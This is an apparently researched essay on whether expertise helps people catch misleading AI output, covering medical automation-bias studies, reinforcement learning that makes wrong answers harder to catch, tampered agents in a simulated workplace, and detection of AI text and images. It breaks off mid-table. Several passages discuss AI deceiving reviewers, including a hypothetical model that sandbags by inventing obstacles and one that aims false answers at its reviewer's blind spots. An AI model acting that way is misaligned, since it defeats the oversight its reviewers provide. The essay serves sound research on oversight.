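Reviewers of language models mostly read text, and so did the doctors in one of the medical experiments. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Every case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

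Junior residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, 77.3% of the time with sound estimates and 45.3% of the time with wrong ones. Senior residents, who had all trained in breast imaging, fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%. In cancer cases, where a wrong estimate could make a patient look safe, the juniors' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The seniors' median ratings were 5 for sound estimates and 1 for wrong ones, while the juniors' were 4 and 3. The seniors trusted the AI more than the juniors did when it was right and less when it was wrong, as we would expect from greater sensitivity (d′) rather than general suspicion.

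The seniors in this experiment resisted wrong advice much better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. One likely reason is that their task was easier. The reports described the findings in words, so nobody had to interpret an image, and the researchers had checked that each description fitted the intended diagnosis. A resident who knew how a typical cancer is described could see that a low estimate contradicted the report. The patients were fictional, so the researchers set the correct answers by agreement between two radiologists, with no biopsies or patient records to confirm them.

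Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested a system bad enough for its users to notice. It had done well on laboratory images but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the study, all X-rays of arms and hands. Each of the 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers (the staff who take such images) judged three examinations. The AI's feedback generally made them more accurate, but not when it was wrong, and not for students when the X-ray showed an abnormality. Participants said they trusted the AI less at the end than at the beginning, but with three examinations each, they had little opportunity to learn when it failed.

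Experience reduced automation bias in all of these experiments. They can't show that knowledge alone is responsible, since senior doctors are also older and more used to contradicting people. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others do.

### What the AI does not mention

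In most of those tests, the AI's output contained a false statement, and the doctor could look at the place it referred to. Omissions are harder to check. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

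All ten were professionals. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it compared aided with unaided reading, so difficult cases can't easily explain the drop. A reviewer can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but checking for a missed cancer means searching the whole image, which is the work the AI is supposed to save. In the aneurysm experiment, many of the radiologists assumed the manufacturer had designed the program to miss very little, and they worried little about what it might have missed.

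An auditor who reads only the actions an AI has flagged is in a similar position. Even if she can recognize a dangerous command, she may never see it because the AI didn't flag it.

Some failures are also invisible to an expert who sees one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The doctors who used it knew a great deal about sepsis. But, as Sánchez points out, they saw its alerts one patient at a time, and nobody can judge an error rate that way. Finding the error rate required statistical analysis of thousands of patients' records.

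### Doctors advised by a language model

Written advice can come with an argument, which makes it harder to dismiss than a mark on a scan. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

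Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given a set that included errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over six cases. Both groups received sound advice in three of those cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the other three, the loss there was about 28 points.

Everyone in the trial was a qualified doctor and had taken the course, and this was not enough to protect them from a misleading AI. Because they all had both, the trial can't show how much medical knowledge or the course helped.

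Doctors may not follow an AI's bad advice only because it comes from a machine. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases, so doctors who follow it may be doing so because people generally follow advice when they are unsure.

Experts can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss correct advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians gained so little from it because some of them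 held on to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

A doctor who rejected everything an AI suggested would never be misled by it but would get no benefit from it. Reviewers therefore need to accept correct advice as well as reject wrong advice. Of the experiments above, the one with written breast-imaging cases has the clearest evidence of experts doing both.

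Sánchez proposes that AI helps doctors when they can easily check its output. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI support raised the number of cancers that screening found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The system pointed to a place in an image that a radiologist could look at. Checking a diagnosis argued in fluent prose takes nearly as much reasoning as making the diagnosis. None of the trials tested this explanation directly, but *Cognitive reshaping* also reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify. If the proposal is right, subject expertise protects a reviewer partly because it makes checking easier, and it will protect less where checking is slow even for an expert.

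### Errors that have survived earlier reviewers

The AI in these medical experiments was not trying to deceive its reviewers. Either the researchers chose its errors or a product made them by accident. Accidental errors can be obvious to a specialist. A system that aims to deceive would choose errors that its reviewer is unlikely to notice, and training on human approval can favour such errors even when the system has no aim to deceive. The medical results therefore probably overstate how well experts would do against a misleading model.

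In 2024, Wen and colleagues measured how much harder a model's errors become to catch after reinforcement learning that rewards approval. They used two small models, far weaker than today's, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote short programs. People judged each model's answers from before and after this training, without knowing which version had produced them.

For the reading task, the researchers trained the model in two ways, basing the reward either on people's ratings of arguments in the same kind of task or on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated their reviewers, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

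| | Reviewers' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers they approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the models' answers more convincing but barely more correct. Reviewers of the reading task did worse than chance after the model was trained on task-specific ratings. Carelessness does not explain the change, because reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

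The programming results show how this kind of training can undermine expertise. Reviewers often looked first for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and then ran some tests. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. After training, they could pass all of the three to five tests a reviewer ran, and they were harder to read. They also contained fewer of the familiar mistakes, so knowing what to look for helped reviewers less than it had with the untrained model.

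These reviewers were competent but not leading specialists. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork for the reading task. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared more and less capable reviewers, so the experiment can't show whether senior engineers would have been harder to mislead.

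Time limits probably mattered as well. Readers had three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, and programmers had ten minutes per program. An expert with a few hours might have caught most of the errors these reviewers missed, because the errors could be found. The researchers identified the wrong programs by running a fuller set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, and they knew the right answers to the reading questions because other people had worked on them without a time limit.

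Later work with stronger models gives little reason to expect that moderate knowledge is enough to protect a reviewer. In 2026, Jones and colleagues had GPT-4.5 argue for false answers, and participants who rated their own expertise more highly were no harder to persuade. That experiment did not include specialists either.

### Did technical professionals do worse with a compromised agent?

One experiment appears to show experts doing worse than other people. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, recruited 303 people online to do tasks with an AI agent in HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace they had built. The nine tasks included choosing a job applicant, answering email, comparing travel options and reviewing code. In every task, the researchers had tampered with something the agent relied on, so that it misled its user, for example with a skewed recommendation, or acted against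 the user's interests. Each participant did three tasks and later said whether anything had seemed unusual.

Among participants who saw only a general warning at the start, technical professionals noticed something in 6.8% of cases and everyone else in 9.6%. In a task where the agent recommended malicious software, none of the professionals noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox".

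Their explanation is that experts use their knowledge to judge what the agent produces, such as whether the code is good, and take for granted that the agent produced it in a trustworthy way. A programmer can see that a suggested function will do its job, but can't tell from the function that someone has tampered with the guide the agent took it from. On this account, good work even makes experts more trusting, because they take it as evidence that the process is sound.

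This explanation is plausible, and it would reconcile HAT-Lab with the medical experiments. A radiologist can compare a wrong suggestion with the scan, whereas some of the tampering in HAT-Lab left little trace in the finished work. But the evidence that the experts really did worse is weak, so an explanation may not be needed.

#### How firm is the gap?

Li and colleagues tested ten factors, including age, education and trust in AI, for a statistical link with noticing the deception, but they did not test technical expertise. The published percentages allow a rough test. Each person did three tasks, so the percentages correspond to the 69 professionals noticing the deception in 14 of 207 cases and the 114 others in 33 of 342. If the groups were equally perceptive, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four. The professionals also noticed less often under two stronger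 kinds of warning (18.4% against 21.5%, and 22.2% against 26.5%). Combining all three comparisons gives a p-value of about 0.17, which is still compatible with chance. Both calculations treat one person's three tasks as independent, so they overstate the strength of the evidence.

The figures for single tasks are weaker still. In the malicious software task, 8.1% is consistent with three people out of 37, and there were probably about 22 professionals. If 8.1% of professionals in general would notice, there would still be about a one-in-six chance that nobody in a group of 22 did.

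It is also unclear who was in each group. Li and colleagues describe three randomly assigned warning groups of about 100 people each, but their comparison of experts and others has groups of 183, 60 and 60. That comparison includes 119 professionals, and 119 participants gave IT or technical work as their occupation. If these are the same people, the "experts" had no special knowledge of the subject in seven of the nine tasks, such as reading a patient questionnaire or choosing a job applicant. All the participants had also volunteered through a website that pays people to take part in research, and engineers who do that may differ from those a company would hire to audit an AI.

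Another problem with the measure is that it gives a hit rate but no false alarm rate, because the agent was compromised in every task. Li and colleagues counted participants as noticing if they answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked about anything unusual. The professionals may have been worse at telling a compromised agent from a sound one, or they may have seen enough odd software behaviour to call fewer things unusual. Under the general warning, only 2.7% of all answers correctly described what had gone wrong.

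Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of cases, compared with 10.7% for those with less education, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Li and colleagues treat this as more evidence for their paradox. But a higher degree is not the same as knowledge of the task. They also did not separate the effect of education from that of age, even though participants aged 35 or over noticed less than younger ones.

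HAT-Lab therefore suggests that a technical background gives little protection of its own, but it does not establish that experts are easier to deceive. If we take the counts under the general warning at face value, the professionals' true rate of noticing could plausibly be at most about two percentage points higher than everyone else's. People who had had bad experiences with AI, or were unsure whether they had, noticed more than those who had not (9.5% against 5.0%). Frequent users of AI noticed no more than occasional users.

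### Experts reviewing the strongest models

None of the experiments above had leading specialists checking the work of the most capable models. Suppose such a model is helping with a research project and does less than it could. It gives up on a solution that was working and reports an obstacle that does not exist.

An invented obstacle creates a false belief about what is possible, so inventing one would be closer to deception than anything in the medical experiments. Subject expertise should help, because a reviewer needs some knowledge of the research to see that the abandoned solution would have worked.

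But even a strong model can fail a hard task because it lacks the ability, and a reviewer who sees one failure can't easily tell whether the model underperformed on purpose. To find out, someone would have to compare its results on many similar tasks, just as it took records from thousands of patients to expose the sepsis program's failures.

#### When the expert's own answer is wrong

A model can also be more accurate than the person who checks it. GPT-4 working alone outscored the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists other comparisons in which language models outperformed physicians at diagnosis and at recommending treatment. When such a model and an expert disagree, the expert may well be wrong.

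Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 98% of them right, while an expert working alone gets 90% of them right. Their mistakes are unrelated, and when both get a question wrong, they give different wrong answers. The expert rejects every answer that differs from her own.

| | Expert agrees | Expert disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 882 | 98 |
| Model wrong | 0 | 20 |

She catches all 20 of the model's errors, which is more than anyone managed in the experiments above. But she also rejects 98 correct answers, so about five in six of her objections are wrong. If the company trains the model on her verdicts, the model will learn some of her errors.

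Her knowledge is still useful because it narrows 1,000 answers down to 118 that need a second look, and one in six of those is wrong, compared with one in 50 overall. But her disagreement no longer settles whether an answer is wrong. Someone has to work out whether she or the AI is mistaken, using a check that doesn't rely on the authority of either, such as an experiment, a recalculation or a test of the program.

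This example also assumes that she reaches her own answer before seeing the model's. If she reads the model's first, she may follow it, as many very experienced radiologists seem to have done. The example also assumes that the model's errors are accidental. A model trying to mislead her could give false answers only on questions where she was likely to make the same mistake, and the cell of the table that is now zero would then include those cases.

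When a reviewer can't answer a question at all, she has nothing to compare with the model's answer. She can still look for contradictions or check individual steps, and debate, in which an opponent points out flaws, is meant to help judges in this position. But unlike the senior residents, she doesn't know what the right answer should look like. Her expertise therefore protects her on fewer questions as models improve, and the protection probably disappears first where the work is hardest to verify.

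Using AI may also weaken a reviewer's expertise. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. They found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and three months is too short to show lasting harm. If the decline is real, though, even experienced doctors can lose some of the skill they need to notice when the system is wrong.

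## Do writers, analysts or police recognise AI-made text and images better?

A reviewer who can tell that an AI wrote a report still doesn't know whether the report is true. Some people are also good at judging content but bad at recognising whether an AI wrote it. Times Higher Education's *AI-authored abstracts ‘more authentic’ than human-written ones* covers a study in which peer reviewers could not reliably tell AI-written abstracts from human ones. Lennart Nacke, one of the researchers, said the same reviewers could clearly assess the quality of the research the abstracts described.

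Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked people to judge separately whether news items were written by a person or a machine and whether they were legitimate. Participants who said they were more familiar with fake news did better on both ratings, with correlations of 0.35 for origin and 0.29 for legitimacy, so the two skills may have something in common. But about 98% of the items were machine-made, so anyone inclined to call everything machine-made would have scored very well on origin without being able to tell the difference. The reported numbers also conflict, because 1,054 participants judging at least five items each would have made over 5,000 judgements, but the paper analyses only 2,318.

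Recognising AI-made material is still a useful test of expertise because researchers know which items are AI-made, whereas people can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was manipulative.

### Nine readers and 60 articles

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read 60 non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other half from those articles' titles and subtitles, so the topics matched.

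Five of the readers often used language models for writing work, such as editing. They flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. Four others either did not use language models or used them only for other purposes. They flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and 52.5% of the human ones. Sensitivity (d′) was about 3.3 for the frequent users and 0.1 for the others. People judging whether someone is lying average 0.24.

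The four poor performers didn't know they were guessing. Their confidence averaged 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the frequent users.

Russell and colleagues then gave the frequent users four new sets of 60 articles, without telling them which earlier answers had been wrong. One set used a different company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another used articles that GPT-4o had written and then paraphrased sentence by sentence. The last two used o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. For the final set, the researchers compiled a guide from the frequent users' lists of giveaways and instructed o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone using the guide.

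| AI articles written by | Average hit rate | Average false alarm rate | Lowest individual hit rate | Hit rate of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 16.7% | 96.7% |
| o1-pro, told to evade detection | 74.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 100% |

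The majority vote of the five reviewers was right on 299 of the 300 articles and never labelled a human-written article as AI-made. Most of the drop in detection on o1-pro's articles came from one copyeditor, who had done well on the earlier sets but caught only five of o1-pro's 30 ordinary articles and none of its disguised ones. The other four still caught, on average, 95% of the ordinary articles and 92.5% of the disguised ones.

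#### What the frequent users noticed

The readers explained every verdict in writing. Just over half of the frequent users' explanations mentioned vocabulary, such as "testament" and "crucial", which these models used far more than journalists do. About a third mentioned sentence structure, such as examples regularly given in threes. Readers also noticed vague, optimistic conclusions and quotations in which every expert sounded like the article itself. One reader noticed that certain names kept recurring, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included somebody called Emily or Sarah.

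The four other readers often looked at similar features but drew the wrong conclusions. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which particular words the models overused. They expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse was true. They also attributed neutral prose to AI, although it is common in newspapers.

These articles had strong cues, unlike most human lies. Pangram, a commercial detection program, caught 98% of the AI articles across the five sets and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. Readers who knew the cues could therefore do extremely well, and knowing them made a much larger difference than Hartwig and Bond's analysis suggests it could in lie detection.

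#### How the researchers found their experts

Nine people are too few to show how well any profession does, and the five experts were not typical heavy users because they were selected for their accuracy. Russell and colleagues began with five readers, one of whom edited AI text daily and scored almost perfectly. To find others like that reader, they recruited ten people who often used language models, had edited AI text and had a background in writing or editing. The five who got at least four right on a test of five difficult articles went on to the full set of 60. Four of them got at least 54 right and joined the original reader to make up the five experts.

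The researchers chose these people for doing well on the same articles, so the 92.7% partly reflects that selection. The four later sets are a fairer test, and the group's results on them show that the skill was real.

Six of the ten recruits did not qualify, so using AI often and working with words did not guarantee the required standard. Some of the six may still have been good at recognising AI text, since a reader with a 70% chance of being right on each difficult article would fail the five-article test almost half the time. But only about one person in five would pass it by guessing, and nobody could plausibly get 54 out of 60 that way. The recruits' background does seem to have helped, but the group is too small to show by how much.

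Three of the four poor performers also worked with words, one as a writer, one in transcription and editing, and one as an English tutor, copywriter and author. The fourth worked in finance and used chatbots every day, though not for writing. In this small group, neither a writing job nor daily use of AI was enough on its own. The experts combined language work with daily or weekly use of AI, so it is unclear whether someone who reads AI prose all day but has no background in editing would do as well.

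Even readers with a d′ of 3.3 make many false accusations when AI-written material is rare. Suppose an editor with these readers' average hit and false alarm rates checks 1,000 articles, ten of them written by AI. The editor would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly suspect about 33 human writers. Five such readers voting together should do better. They made no false accusations on 150 human-written articles, which is consistent with a true false alarm rate anywhere from zero to about 2%.

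Russell and colleagues did not examine whether the articles were accurate, so their results don't show whether these readers would also be unusually good at finding false claims.

### Writers, teachers and linguists

Most studies of professionals have found no comparable ability. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 of people trying to tell AI-made from human-made material. Many of the participants judged the kind of material they handled at work.

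| Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 63 university lecturers | Academic writing in German | Recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones |
| 20 oral and maxillofacial surgeons | Full-length research papers | 54% right |
| 17 medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 56% right |
| 20 university language instructors | Translations into Arabic | Recognised 28% of machine translations |
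| 21 security professionals | Phishing material in several media | 57% right |
| 2 raters of physical therapy applicants | Personal statements | 97% and 99% right on AI statements |

The lecturers' results correspond to a d′ of about 0.5, which is twice the average for judging human lies but far below what the frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study achieved.

Only two of the review's 24 estimates for text were reliably above chance, and neither came from professionals. That count is too low, because Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of people in each study and ignored how many items each person judged. Under that method, a study with two raters can't produce a reliable result, however many statements they classify correctly. The physical therapy raters agreed with each other almost perfectly and hardly ever missed an AI statement, which is unlikely to be luck.

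In *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?*, 72 linguists who reviewed for leading journals tried to tell whether research abstracts were written by AI or by people. According to Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Writing*, they were wrong almost 62% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Their training concerns how people use language, and ChatGPT was new at the time, so few of them could have had much practice with its prose.

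Teachers' accuracy depends on the kind of text they read. The 28 medical educators in *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?* correctly attributed an average of 2.7 out of four reflections on clinical placements, when guessing would give 2. In *Can AI Write MCQs?*, nurse educators correctly judged whether AI or a person had written exam questions 51.4% of the time. A multiple-choice question has little room for the vagueness or odd polish that can appear in a personal reflection.

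*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* describes the existing studies as "incomparable in almost every aspect", including genre, language and AI model. Most of the studies in Ramos's review reported only the accuracy of the whole group, so an average near 55% could conceal a few people as skilled as the five frequent users.

Expecting an AI may matter as well as knowing its habits. In another experiment that Ramos describes, with only 21 participants, people who had been told that their conversation partner might be a chatbot correctly judged whether it was one 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who had not been told. A teacher marking ordinary homework, unlike a participant in an experiment on AI text, may not be expecting AI.

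### Intelligence analysts and AI-made images

The general public is not much better with images, sound or video. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers covering 86,155 participants, using "deepfake" to mean any AI-made content meant to pass as real. Its preprint, *As good as chance*, reports an overall accuracy of 55.5% (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 62.1%). Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, and none of these figures was reliably above chance. A related analysis estimated that people recognised only 39% of the fakes, so participants seem to have judged most items to be real.

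*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found a similar average of 56.1% for still pictures of faces. This average, from 36 studies with 13,197 participants, was reliably above chance, though results varied widely between studies.

Intelligence analysts might do better, since their work includes judging whether sources are genuine. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated*, tested 32 analysts employed by the US government in 2024. Each analyst judged 40 images of people before a half-hour lesson and 40 after it, with no time limit on any image. The AI images came from three widely used generators (Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly). Nearly all the images formed pairs, with one real and one AI-made picture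 of a similar scene.

In Kamali and colleagues' study, the analysts scored 72% before the lesson. Members of the public had earlier scored about 75% on the larger pool of images from which the researchers drew the analysts' set. The two groups did not judge exactly the same images, so a gap of a few points means little, but there is no sign that being an analyst helped.

Experience with digital forensics, which includes checking whether files and images are authentic, may have helped. Analysts without this experience were right 62.7% of the time before the lesson. Those with less than a year scored 74.5%, and those with more than a year scored 73.9%. (One sentence in the paper gives the lowest figure for analysts with experience, evidently by mistake.) Each group had only about ten people. If the difference is real, less than a year of experience helped about as much as more than a year.

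Using AI tools made less difference to accuracy. Analysts who rarely used them scored 68.4% and frequent users 72.4%, a gap that could easily be chance. False alarm rates differed much more, with infrequent users mistaking 40.5% of the real images for AI and daily users only 18.5%. If the accuracy figures and false alarm rates describe the same people, frequent users must have recognised only about 63% of the AI images, compared with 77% for infrequent users. Frequent users' d′ would then be about 1.2, compared with 1.0 for infrequent users, and using AI tools would mainly have made analysts readier to accept an image as real.

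#### What a half-hour lesson changed

In the lesson, an expert showed the analysts 50 AI-made images and seven real ones, and pointed out flaws to look for, such as impossible hands, waxy skin, garbled lettering and shadows that fell the wrong way. The real images also had flaws, such as marks from file compression, so that analysts would not treat every oddity as proof of AI.

Kamali and colleagues report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4), and that most of the improvement was on real images. But their detailed results imply a smaller gain, mostly on AI images.

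To make sure the second round was not simply easier, the researchers divided the images into two sets. One group of analysts saw Set A before the lesson and Set B after it, and the other group saw them in the opposite order. The table, calculated from the paper's regression results, compares the two groups' accuracy on the same images.

| | Set A, before lesson | Set A, after lesson | Set B, before lesson | Set B, after lesson |
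|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 72% | 78% | 68% | 73% |
| Real images | 67% | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| AI images | 78% | 87% | 77% | 84% |

Analysts who had taken the lesson scored 5 or 6 points higher on the same images than analysts who had not yet taken it. The published figure of 9 points is the difference between two groups' improvements. The group that finished with Set A improved by 10 points, from 68% to 78%, and the group that finished with Set B improved by 1 point, from 72% to 73%. Both groups took the lesson, so the 9-point difference mainly shows that Set A was easier. Comparing scores on the same images also reduces the gain on real images from 14 points to about 3 and raises the gain on AI images from 4 to about 8.

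The lesson still worked. Kamali and colleagues also calculated d′ directly from the analysts' answers and found that it rose by 0.36, which is close to what the table implies and unlikely to be due to chance. The analysts became slightly more inclined to call images AI-made, but that change could have been due to chance.

Analysts with no forensics experience gained the most, about 9 points, which brought them roughly to where their more experienced colleagues had started. Those with more than a year's experience gained 2 points. The groups are too small for a firm comparison. Everyone took the second test straight after the lesson, so the study didn't measure how long the benefit lasted.

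### Police officers and people who never forget a face

Some police forces have super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, who can identify suspects from photographs or video. They might also be good at spotting fake faces. Their ability seems to be largely innate, so how well they do would reflect talent more than experience.

Ramon, Vowels and Groh (2024) recruited Berlin police officers who had already taken a demanding face-recognition test built from real police material, and asked them to spot videos in which software had altered faces. The correlation between officers' rank on the face test and their rank at spotting fakes did not differ reliably from zero in either of two tasks. It was 0.12 when 89 officers chose the fake from a pair of videos, and −0.03 when 65 officers judged videos one at a time.

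The researchers also compared super-recognisers, most of them civilians, with other people and found no reliable advantage, although the results for single videos slightly favoured the super-recognisers. These comparisons concern skill with faces, so they don't show whether police officers in general do better or worse than civilians. The videos were several years old, and the moving pictures may have contained glitches anyone could see.

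Super-recognisers have an advantage with still pictures of invented faces. In *Too good to be true*, by James Dunn and colleagues, 36 super-recognisers and 89 motivated volunteers with above-average face skills judged 200 faces, half of them AI-made. Dolan (2026) reports in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* that the super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the volunteers 50.7%. The AI faces tended to have unusually average proportions, and super-recognisers were more likely to call such faces artificial. The volunteers relied more on age and wrongly assumed that older-looking faces were real.

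Unlike the volunteers, the super-recognisers were more often right when they felt sure. This is what we would expect if only the super-recognisers were responding to a valid cue. But the two groups overlapped a good deal, and some of the best scores came from people who were not super-recognisers, so an employer who recruited only super-recognisers would miss some of the people who are best at this task.

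In earlier experiments, super-recognisers beat chance at detecting faces made by StyleGAN2. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested super-recognisers on faces from StyleGAN2's successor, StyleGAN3. The super-recognisers' d′ was 0.02, which means they could not tell the new faces from photographs.

Ordinary participants did worse than chance, with a d′ of about −0.5, because they called AI faces real more often than they called photographs real. They seem to have taken a typical, familiar-looking face as a sign of a real person, when it was weak evidence that the face was AI-made. People judging human lies seldom do this badly, since they have no strong cue to misread.

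New participants received about five minutes of training with examples and feedback. Afterwards, super-recognisers scored a d′ of 0.74 and ordinary participants scored roughly zero, which is chance level. Both groups benefited by a similar amount, so the super-recognisers kept their lead. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers had been using something other than the visible flaws the training pointed out.

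### Why familiarity helps, and why it may not last

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for expert intuition, valid cues and clear feedback, explain much of this pattern. AI-written articles had valid cues, at least in 2024. A freelancer who edits ChatGPT's drafts for a living knows where every draft came from, so each one serves as a labelled example. After some hundreds of them, the freelancer has learned the patterns in the model's writing without deliberately studying them. A lecturer who marks essays may see just as much AI prose, but students don't usually say which essays a chatbot wrote. Police officers and intelligence analysts also lack such labels unless their job includes checking files or images.

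Familiarity here means having closely read material known to be AI-made, and casual users of AI tools have done much less of that. In one study that Ramos reviewed, 104 adults judged images, and neither using AI tools nor working in the media reliably affected their ability to recognise AI images. Casual use may even be harmful if it makes people overconfident. Amy Dawel, a researcher on *Too good to be true*, says in ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* that people who have played with popular tools think they can still tell the difference, although those tools don't show how realistic the best face generators have become.

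Cues that people learn from one model can fail on another. The copyeditor whom o1-pro fooled took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro often used them too. The copyeditor had not mentioned formality when judging the sets with Claude's articles and the paraphrased ones. Another of the five experts relied heavily on a mental list of AI words and did worse on the Claude set, wrongly flagging 30% of its human articles. Three others who had never used Claude had no trouble with it, so some readers had learned to recognise habits that Claude shared with the model they already knew.

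Images have changed in the same way. The 104 adults recognised 63.7% of AI images overall, but only 29% of those from the FLUX.1-dev generator. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* suggests that knowing the person in the picture may not help people spot AI images either. All the AI images in Kamali and colleagues' study came from 2024 systems, and counting fingers, a check an analyst might have learned then, may be of little use now.

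Professional writers may also be losing an advantage. AI fiction has tended towards clichés and needless explanation, which a trained writer ought to notice. But *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human* (2025) reports that readers preferred passages by models trained on authors' own books to passages by graduates of creative writing programmes. A reader who equates clumsy prose with AI would misjudge such passages. If people pick up the words that chatbots favour, those words will also become weaker evidence of AI. Vocabulary already featured in 31% of the explanations that the five frequent users gave when they mistook a human writer's text for AI.

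AI text still contains detectable signs of its origin, at least in the collections used in two studies. When Russell and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o to identify AI articles, it caught 71% of them overall but only 7% of the disguised ones. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested models on 36,427 documents and found that, by November 2026, the best could do about as well as specialised detection programs when given the same kind of simple request.

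No published experiment appears to have tested whether frequent users can still see those signs in text from the language models of late 2026, which are far more capable than o1-pro. People who have kept editing AI drafts may have learned to recognise patterns in the new models' writing, but someone who passed a test in 2024 and has not edited AI drafts since may do little better than the four readers who were guessing.

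## Do training, procedures and tools help more than a professional background?

Detectives and laypeople catch human lies about equally well, and the radiologists who best resisted a misleading AI had needed years of practice to do so. An organisation that can't rely on professional background can still train its reviewers, change how they work, or give them software that points out what they miss. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but mostly with human liars and with students or paid online participants as judges. The approaches can therefore usually be compared with professional background only indirectly.

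### Training people to spot lies

A 2016 meta-analysis combined 30 experiments comparing people trained in lie detection with untrained people. The 3,614 participants were mostly students. Training helped by an average of g = 0.33. Like d, g measures a gap in standard deviations, with a slight correction for small samples. The gap between professionals and laypeople who judged the same recordings was −0.025.

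To turn 0.33 into percentage points, we need to know how widely people's scores spread. Participants judged about 20 statements each on average. If everyone has a 54% chance of being right on each one, the standard deviation of their scores is about 11 points:

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 20) ≈ 0.11

An effect of 0.33 then raises accuracy by about 4 percentage points, from 54% to 58%. The average trained person would outscore about 63% of untrained people. The table applies the same conversion to different kinds of training.

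| What the training covered | Experiments | Effect (g) | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
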